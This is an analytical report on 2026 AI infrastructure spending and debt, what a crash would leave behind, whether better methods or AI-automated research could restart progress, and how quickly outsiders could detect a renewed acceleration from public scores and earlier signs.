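| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
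| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion | Over $210 billion |

Their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft spent less than it had planned, but 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* reports that this was because its suppliers delivered capacity late. Nvidia's data-centre sales also show strong demand. They came to $107.6 billion in the quarter, and hyperscalers bought a little over half, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investors' website.

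The four companies expect to spend more in 2027. Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* puts the likely total at more than $1 trillion, or around $1.6 trillion with Oracle and smaller cloud companies. If all $1.6 trillion were spent in the United States, it would be about 5% of US output, not far below the 7% of national output that Britain spent on railways in 1847.

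If spending rises from $730 billion to $1 trillion, it will have grown by 37%. Combined with improvements in price-performance, that would increase compute about 1.9-fold, compared with about 2.6-fold at the pace of the past year. The four companies may well spend more than $1 trillion, and leading laboratories can keep increasing their compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. But under the companies' current plans, growth in the total supply would slow in 2027 even without a crash.

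Price-performance may also be improving more slowly than usual. Microsoft's finance chief expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 partly because memory and storage cost more. Paying higher prices raises capital spending without adding compute.

The four companies can no longer pay for all this as comfortably as they used to. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow totaling $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. The four will have to fund any further increase from higher revenue or outside financing.

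By a rough calculation, the four companies would need about $218 billion a year in revenue to cover depreciation on their 2026 and 2027 infrastructure spending, before paying for electricity, staff and interest. This assumes that they all have the same mix of spending as Alphabet and that data centres last 20 years on average. Alphabet says that about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

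Revenue is growing quickly too. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48% over the year and Amazon's grew 39%. Anthropic's annualized sales were $81 billion in October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. OpenAI's position looks weaker. Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 but could burn through $45 billion of cash, about 80% more than it had forecast.

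Much of this revenue comes from companies that invest in and buy from one another. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both also sell it compute. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD bought shares when Anthropic went public. If Anthropic missed its targets, its suppliers could lose both sales and the value of their investments, as Lucent did with its loans to customers.

### Borrowing and the November fall

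CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that AI companies have borrowed over $500 billion in 2026. Hyperscalers raised $279 billion of that, more than 2.5 times their total for 2025. Wells Fargo analysts estimate that the bond market has financed about a third of this year's AI capital spending, a larger share than in the telecoms boom.

Lenders have begun to charge AI companies more, but the increase depends heavily on the borrower. A spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe borrower such as the American government, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The table shows how much AI companies' spreads widened in the three months to early December, and how much this would add to the yearly cost of a new $10 billion loan.

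| Borrower | Typical rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest per year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $15 million |
| Chip makers | 30 | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 118 | $118 million |
| Oracle | 178 | $178 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 | $557 million |

The four largest companies can ignore an increase of 15 basis points. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would have to pay about 17.5% a year on new unsecured bonds, and it plans to avoid issuing any at such rates through 2027. It can still borrow at 7–7.5% if it offers its chips as security. An imposed slowdown that began in the debt market would therefore probably hit companies like CoreWeave first, and it would affect frontier AI development mainly if developers depended on those companies for compute.

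Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and to fall in 2029, when it plans to fund growth from its own earnings (聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*).

Some of the newest loans will also need refinancing around that time. 董's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债* describes deals in which special-purpose companies borrow money to buy chips and lease them out. The chips that secure the loans lose value much faster than buildings, and some deals combine short bank loans with leases of 15 to 19 years. The borrowers are in effect counting on being able to replace those loans on similar terms between 2028 and 2032. If lenders refused, a company might have to sell its chips while others were selling theirs.

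In November, the S&P 500 fell more than 11% below its record before recovering about half the loss, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Investors worried about AI profits, high interest rates and the Democrats' election victories, which could bring tighter rules for the industry. Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre* reports that Nvidia fell 27% over the month, partly because of a scandal around its chief executive. AI shares were still recovering on 1 December, though traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)).

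One bad month is weak evidence about spending in 2027. Railway construction kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked, and AI companies have also made large commitments. By the end of September, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion equal 11 years of revenue at October's rate. If confidence has really fallen, the effect on compute might not appear until 2028 or 2029.

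### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's record share sale in the same month raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Boursorama gives $93.5 billion, which would be the total if the banks had also sold the extra 15% of shares that such deals usually allow. Anthropic raised another $26 billion from private buyers.

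Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The sale brings the total to nearly $240 billion, enough to pay outright for the $140 billion training system that Nesov projects for 2028 but less than a third of the cost of the one for 2030. A company with that much cash can keep building for a year or two after investors have lost interest, and it could buy equipment cheaply from competitors that ran out of money.

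Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 launch price within a week, then recovered. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the pre-training delay, they rose 15.9%. Other AI shares also rose that day, so the delay may not have been the reason. But Világgazdaság suggests why shareholders might welcome the delay, since most of the company's compute spending goes on things customers don't directly pay for.

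A voluntary slowdown might therefore pay for the next acceleration. If Anthropic stopped everything except serving paying customers, and the first-half proportions still held, it would save roughly $7 billion a quarter at its recent rate of spending. Saving $140 billion would take almost five years. Anthropic would also have to keep its customers for that long without offering them better models, which would be difficult if rivals were still improving theirs.

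### What a crash would leave behind

Railways and fibre kept most of their usefulness while investors recovered from their losses, but AI chips would lose most of theirs. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, new equipment that does the same work as a $100 chip bought today would cost about $19 in five years, about $9 in seven years (the gap between Britain's first two railway booms) and less than $1 in fifteen years. A shortage would slow the decline in the old chip's value, but a crash would more likely speed it up.

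Engineers could increase the capacity of fibre already in the ground by installing better equipment at each end. An old chip can't be upgraded this way, and it uses more electricity than a new one for the same work.

Buildings, power connections and cooling systems last much longer than chips. A developer that wanted to expand after a crash might buy half-empty data centres cheaply and fill them with new chips. If buildings make up 35% of the usual cost, as they do at Alphabet, and the buyer gets them at an 80% discount, the total cost falls by 28% and the same budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute. This would be a one-time gain of around 4 points on the index.

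Reusing an existing site could save time, which may matter more than the money saved. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, but a buyer that already had the site and electricity would only have to wait for chips. The supply of such sites may be smaller than the spending totals suggest. Microsoft, for example, now puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year ago, which leaves a smaller share for longer-lived assets such as sites.

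### How fast spending can return

British railway investment took about seven years to boom again after the first slump and about fifteen after the second. American telecoms investment was still below its peak after 22 years. A doubling of AI spending within two years of a slump looks optimistic by comparison, although investment has come back that quickly at one AI company.

In 2022 Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Meta cut thousands of jobs, and its capital spending fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. Spending then rose to $39 billion in 2024 and about $72 billion in 2025, and Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. This would be a fivefold increase from 2023 to 2026, or about 1.7-fold a year. If spending grows at that rate, compute grows about 2.4-fold a year.

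Meta had advantages that a whole industry in a slump would lack. It earned large profits from advertising throughout, the cut was small, and chip makers could supply a single recovering customer. Many developers recovering at once would compete for the same chips and lenders. The biggest technology companies might recover in a similar way after a mild slump, because their older businesses would still bring in cash. Companies like OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rely on outside money, would probably take longer to recover.

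The American economy grew by only 2–3% a year while Meta's spending rose fivefold. Meta started spending again because ChatGPT had shown that people wanted to use AI, and because the company's managers were afraid of missing out.

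## Could better methods restart progress without more compute?

Rivalry, scientific successes and a new investment boom would speed up progress mainly by funding more compute. A better method gets more out of the compute developers already have, so it could help even if money, chips or power had run short. Researchers have changed the pace of AI this way at least twice, by reviving neural networks in 2012 and by training models to reason in 2024. AI systems now do much of the research too, which might make such improvements more frequent.

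### Neural networks in 2012

Neural networks were an old idea by 2012. Backpropagation, the standard way of training them, had become widely known in 1986, and in the 1990s banks used small networks to read cheques. But networks with many layers were slow and difficult to train, and simpler methods did as well on most tasks. Most researchers lost interest for about fifteen years, though a few groups, including Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, kept working on neural networks.

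The ImageNet competition changed their minds. It gave programs 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from, then tested them on sorting new photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best program was wrong 28% of the time in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton cut this to 15% with a neural network now known as AlexNet, while the next best entry was wrong 26% of the time. Other teams switched to neural networks, and the best error rate fell to about 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015.

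Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in five or six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. A good method can therefore restart progress with very little money. But AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s, and it succeeded in 2012 because gamers had paid for the development of fast, cheap chips and other researchers had labelled millions of images.

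The breakthrough also gave developers a reason to buy more compute, because larger networks trained on more data kept doing better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular. That works out to about a 5.3-fold increase each year.

### CSET's forecast

In January 2022 CSET predicted that compute could not keep growing at that rate for long, because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion between processors. It said the slowdown might already have begun. CSET expected better algorithms and hardware to make up for part of the loss, but probably not all of it. It also expected researchers to rely less on increasing compute and turn to more specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

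Growth in compute slowed a little, to about 3.55-fold a year on Nesov's figures, though the two rates come from different measures. Progress at the frontier sped up anyway. The limits CSET described were real, but investors postponed them by spending far more than anyone had before. Much the same limits now threaten progress from 2027 to 2030.

CSET correctly predicted that better methods would matter more, but it did not expect them to arrive together with much more compute and in general-purpose models.

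### Why the record barely moved in 2023

The flat year on Epoch AI's index after GPT-4's release was a gap between releases, mostly due to timing, rather than the slowdown CSET had predicted. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, and its competitors needed another year to match it. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The next generation of training systems, with about 100,000 H100 chips, only arrived in 2024.

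Methods were improving in the meantime, but OpenAI used the improvements to make its models cheaper. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November. A better method can therefore leave the record unchanged for a while if developers use it to cut prices.

### Training models to reason

In November 2024, many people thought that progress had stalled. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported that industry insiders had begun to admit that adding data and computing power no longer improved language models as quickly. Scott Stevenson, who runs a legal AI company, said some labs had focused too much on feeding in more language. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, said it was a fantasy to hope that scaling would lead to human-level AI. Altman replied that there was "no wall."

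The new method was already available in early versions of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in September. In Epoch AI's table, the smaller one, o1-mini, scores 136.6, more than six points above the Claude model of that June. The pessimists were partly right about pre-training, though. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, solved 37% of the problems in an American mathematics contest, while the far cheaper reasoning model o3-mini solved 87%.

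OpenAI published few details of its method, but in January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained R1. The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes several attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning, and the program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others:

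advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns to check its work, try another approach and write longer solutions, without examples of how to do so. DeepSeek's experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 16% to 71% on the same mathematics contest.

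If all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that can already solve some of the problems. The method also gave developers two new uses for compute. OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering.

### How much did reasoning models add?

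The 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in its index amounts to about 7 extra points a year. Epoch AI also found a similar gap between the frontier, which has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and models without reasoning training, which have advanced by 6. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because leading developers put their best work into reasoning models.

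In a separate study, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted best.

The date of the break is less certain. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning training can't have caused all of the acceleration from that date. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method fits a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration may be gradual. With only a few record-setting models on either side, the estimated date could plausibly be off by several months. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the earlier, slower rate harder to measure.

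Some of the gain came because reasoning training started with little compute, so developers could increase it quickly. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, and OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Developers could repeat that tenfold increase a few times before reasoning training took up a large part of their compute. The faster pace has lasted, but total compute was also growing rapidly, so we can't tell how long it would have lasted on a fixed number of chips.

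### Do better methods need more compute?

Many methods help only in large models. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to changes whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

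Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that pre-training improves about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about eightfold and nearly a hundredfold. If the largest models stopped growing, researchers might never discover some of the improvements they would have found at the next size up.

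Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, while the rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. This supports Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress.

To separate the two sources of progress, take the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the index rises by 6.5 times the natural logarithm of any increase in compute or efficiency. Compute that grows 3.55-fold a year and methods that triple efficiency each year then contribute

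6.5 × ln 3.55 ≈ 8.2 points, and 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1 points

Together they give about 15 points a year, which matches the actual rate. Better methods could therefore sustain nearly half that rate on fixed compute, if researchers kept finding them as quickly as before. Researchers would probably find them more slowly, because experiments would have to run on the same number of chips while the easiest ideas ran out. AI could help by doing more of the research or by choosing better experiments.

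### When AI improves AI

Cunningham and colleagues start with ordinary research, in which people improve algorithmic efficiency. In most industries each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers brings ever slower growth. They then add a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is a product of three effects:

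return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

If the product is more than 1, progress speeds up by itself even when the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is less than 1, growth fades unless something else keeps increasing.

Two of the effects have rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is about 1. The third effect is the 6.5 points on the index. The condition then becomes

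1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

where x is the extra research effort from one point on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive. Put differently, productivity would have to double every five points.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower in February 2025 and brought engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. If they were right, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so in September 2026 the researchers concluded that the condition had not yet been met, though they thought the loop was getting stronger.

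A feedback loop below the threshold can still amplify progress substantially. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.56, so a gain of 1 leads to a second gain of 0.56, a third of 0.32 and so on, for a total of 2.3. AI could therefore more than double the effect of hiring people and buying chips, but growth would fade if the hiring and buying stopped.

The conclusion depends on how quickly algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and each implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year.

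| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pre-training at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% gain would be enough. But that estimate may come with a faster rise in research effort, which would bring the return back down. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it is too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining acceleration.

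Even a loop that passes the threshold could stop accelerating progress. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. Total costs fall by only about half, because the other step has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speed-up a "growth spurt". They also think AI is more likely to speed up work that a program can check, such as optimising code, than research that needs judgement.

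### What the laboratories measure

AI companies report large increases in what their systems can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April its model also made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. In a policy report published after August, the Institute for Progress describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time.

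The number of lines of code can grow much faster than progress, and companies choose which experiments to publish. In published tests, the models often beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they fail most complex debugging problems.

Anthropic long denied that its pace of progress had doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) describes a warning threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's work plausibly explains the difference. In August, the company reported a speed-up of less than twofold. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is so close to 2 that the August finding is weak evidence against a doubling.

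On 5 November, METR published two reports that went further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, a later filing for the share sale reports that Anthropic has now crossed it, a judgement based partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models.

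The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably contributed a lot at the start.

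Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

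### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The public evidence also supports smaller figures. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Excluding that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's own figure may be higher because it was catching up after a slow start. IFP points out that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, though they couldn't include unreleased models.

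The employees' own estimates are high, but they are weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample and how it framed its questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

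Still, Cotra's reasoning gives some support to a figure near 12. She points out that algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall rate requires algorithmic progress to become more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to algorithms. If experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour would need to be about ten times as productive today, though she considers that figure very uncertain.

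Less AI help is necessary if Anthropic also bought more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company that adds only labour needs 3^(1/0.55) ≈ 7.4 times as much labour to triple its software progress. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs 4.2 times as much. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have increased its research compute as AI produced more ideas to test, and estimates that in that case AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because chips for experiments are counted separately.

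AI very probably sped up Anthropic's research in 2026. It may plausibly have doubled the overall rate, but that is not firmly established. The speed-up happened while the company was buying chips faster than ever, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers could do without more chips.

### If compute stopped growing

Developers with a fixed number of chips could still devote a larger share of them to running AI researchers. As better methods reduced the compute each one needed, the same chips would support more AI researchers, but experiments would be harder to expand.

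The table shows what might happen to the index if compute stopped growing, with each unit on the logarithmic scale adding 6.5 points. It assumes that a fixed research effort adds the same amount of efficiency each year, so the percentage gains shrink. In the third column, AI gives research labour a one-time tenfold increase, which speeds up research about 3.5-fold by Tadepalli's formula. In the last column, research effort keeps tripling every year.

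| Year | Points gained with fixed research effort | With ten times the labour | With effort tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

A tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress for one year, but even that year is slower than the boom's 15 points a year. To keep tripling research effort with the same chips for experiments, AI would have to multiply labour 7.4-fold every year. If extra labour can't replace experiments at all, the third column is the same as the second. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive, which leaves the largest gap in the evidence.

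A self-sustaining loop would do better than any of the columns, and it is possible in principle without new chips. Another calculation in the same paper puts the extra research effort per index point at the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold of 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the present share, but if OpenAI's 100-fold increase started from a tiny fraction, the share may still be well below half.

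A method found by people could also restart progress without more compute if it used little compute at first. The first reasoning training runs were small enough that developers could have made them many times larger by taking chips from pre-training. Another method like that might bring a year or two of fast progress before it needed more chips than developers had.

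## How soon could one tell that progress had sped up again?

If a trigger sped up progress, the earliest public evidence would probably be a model that beat the old record by more than usual. One such model proves little, because these margins vary even when progress is steady. Outsiders relying only on public scores would need roughly six months to a year of faster releases to be fairly sure that progress had sped up. Chip orders, construction work and new training runs can give earlier warning, but they mostly show that someone expects faster progress.

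### Why public scores react late

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a year of releases gives few data points, and each one is uncertain. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR thought the high upper limit was probably noise from limited test data. The gap between the central estimate and 20 hours is about two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

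METR's older tasks were also too short to measure the newest systems well. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues addresses this by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But changing the tasks can change the measured trend. *METR Time Horizons* describes an earlier update, in January 2026, that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR then estimated a much faster pace of progress, and a reader who saw only the new estimate could have mistaken the revision for a sudden acceleration.

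Epoch AI's index also relies on tests that can become too easy to measure further progress by the best models. Under the index's formula, a model that improves from 143 to 148 should go from 38% to 63% on ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 165 to 170 should go only from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about one more correct answer on a test of 100 questions. If most tests in the index were this easy for the best models, an acceleration would be hard to detect until someone added harder tests.

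Companies also withhold models from the public. In late 2024, many people thought progress had stalled, and part of their evidence was that Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it had promised. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished the model and that it performed well. Anthropic reportedly used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much cheaper to run. Bloomberg had reported disappointing results, so the public had two conflicting accounts and no way to test the model. More recently, METR found three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

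Everyday use is an even worse guide. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that most people noticed less of the progress in 2025 because existing models already answered ordinary questions well enough. That year, the best time horizon on METR's tests rose from 41 minutes to almost five hours, which mostly benefited programmers.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that someone fits a straight line to the record scores since a suspected change of pace. The uncertainty in the line's slope, its standard error, is roughly

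standard error = scatter × √12 / (period × √number of releases)

The scatter is the typical distance of a score from the line. The √12 appears because the standard deviation of dates spread evenly over a period is the length of the period divided by √12.

If a new record comes every seven weeks and the scatter is 1.5 index points, half a year brings about 3.7 records, and the standard error is

1.5 × 3.46 / (0.5 × √3.7) ≈ 5.4 points a year

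By a common rule of thumb, a difference of two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. After six months, the new rate would have to exceed the old one by almost 11 points a year to meet that standard. A rise from 5 to 15 points a year would meet it soon after six months, and a rise from 10 to 15 after about ten months. The length of the period matters more than the number of releases, because a longer period brings more releases and also makes chance variation less able to change the slope of the trend line.

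| Change in the yearly rate | Record every 7 weeks, scatter 1.5 | Record every 14 weeks, scatter 1.5 | Record every 7 weeks, scatter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 points | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 5 to 12 points | 8 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 10 to 15 points | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 5 to 7 points | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months |

These times are optimistic in several ways. At two standard errors, an observer has only an even chance of noticing the change. An 80% chance takes eight months instead of six, and more than twelve instead of ten. The example also assumes the observer knows the old rate exactly. If the slowdown had lasted only a year, the old rate would be uncertain too, and it would take about 13 months to recognise a rise from 10 to 15. Someone who repeats the test after every release will also get more false alarms than the rule implies.

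Evidence begins to accumulate with the first release that reflects the faster pace, which can come long after the event that caused the speed-up. If a new data centre opened in January, a developer might train a model there by summer and put it on sale in autumn. The trend might then become clear the following spring or summer.

### How long it took in practice

The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024 took longer to establish than the example suggests. In early 2025, METR noted in its original study of time horizons that progress might have sped up the year before, but the estimate was based on only six data points. Epoch AI did not publish its curve-fitting study confirming the acceleration until April 2026. Even then, several upward-bending curves did about as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

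One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

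This matters for any future recovery, because progress could return in those fields and stay slow elsewhere. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tests like these could eventually show whether an acceleration is general, but they are too new to have a long trend for comparison.

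METR dates a more recent speed-up, at Anthropic, from October 2025. It published this finding in November 2026, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold one for the year. If well-informed people missed a near-doubling for most of a year, the public could easily miss a smaller recovery for longer.

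### Earlier signs

Someone who needs to know before a release can watch the steps that lead up to it. The lead times in the table are rough estimates based on the construction and training times given earlier.

| Sign | Lead over faster releases | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power orders | 1 to 3 years | Chip makers, utilities and grid operators | Buyers order more than they need; many chips will serve customers |
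| Financing | 1 to 2 years | Companies, in filings to investors | Money can pay for higher prices or old debts |
| Construction | 6 months to 2 years | Companies; Epoch AI, from satellite images and permits | Buildings can stand without chips or power |
| Training starts | 6 to 12 months | Companies, occasionally | A large run can disappoint; a small one can succeed |
| Internal research measures | Up to 6 months | Companies and outside evaluators | Companies choose what to show |
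| Releases | None | Companies; Epoch AI and METR test the models | Few and noisy; the best models may stay internal |

Orders for power and chips are the earliest sign and the easiest to inflate. A developer that needs one gigawatt may ask several utilities for it and build wherever it gets the fastest answer, so adding up the requests counts the same project more than once. During a chip shortage, buyers order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it.

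Revenue and financing can suggest an acceleration when no company has sped up. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company starts with revenue of $90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

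Construction is harder to fake because cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. But images don't show what a company does with its chips. In a 2025 podcast, an Epoch AI researcher said that OpenAI probably already had much larger clusters than any it had used to train a released model. A cluster can open long before it leads to a new product, so an observer who sees it open may expect results too early.

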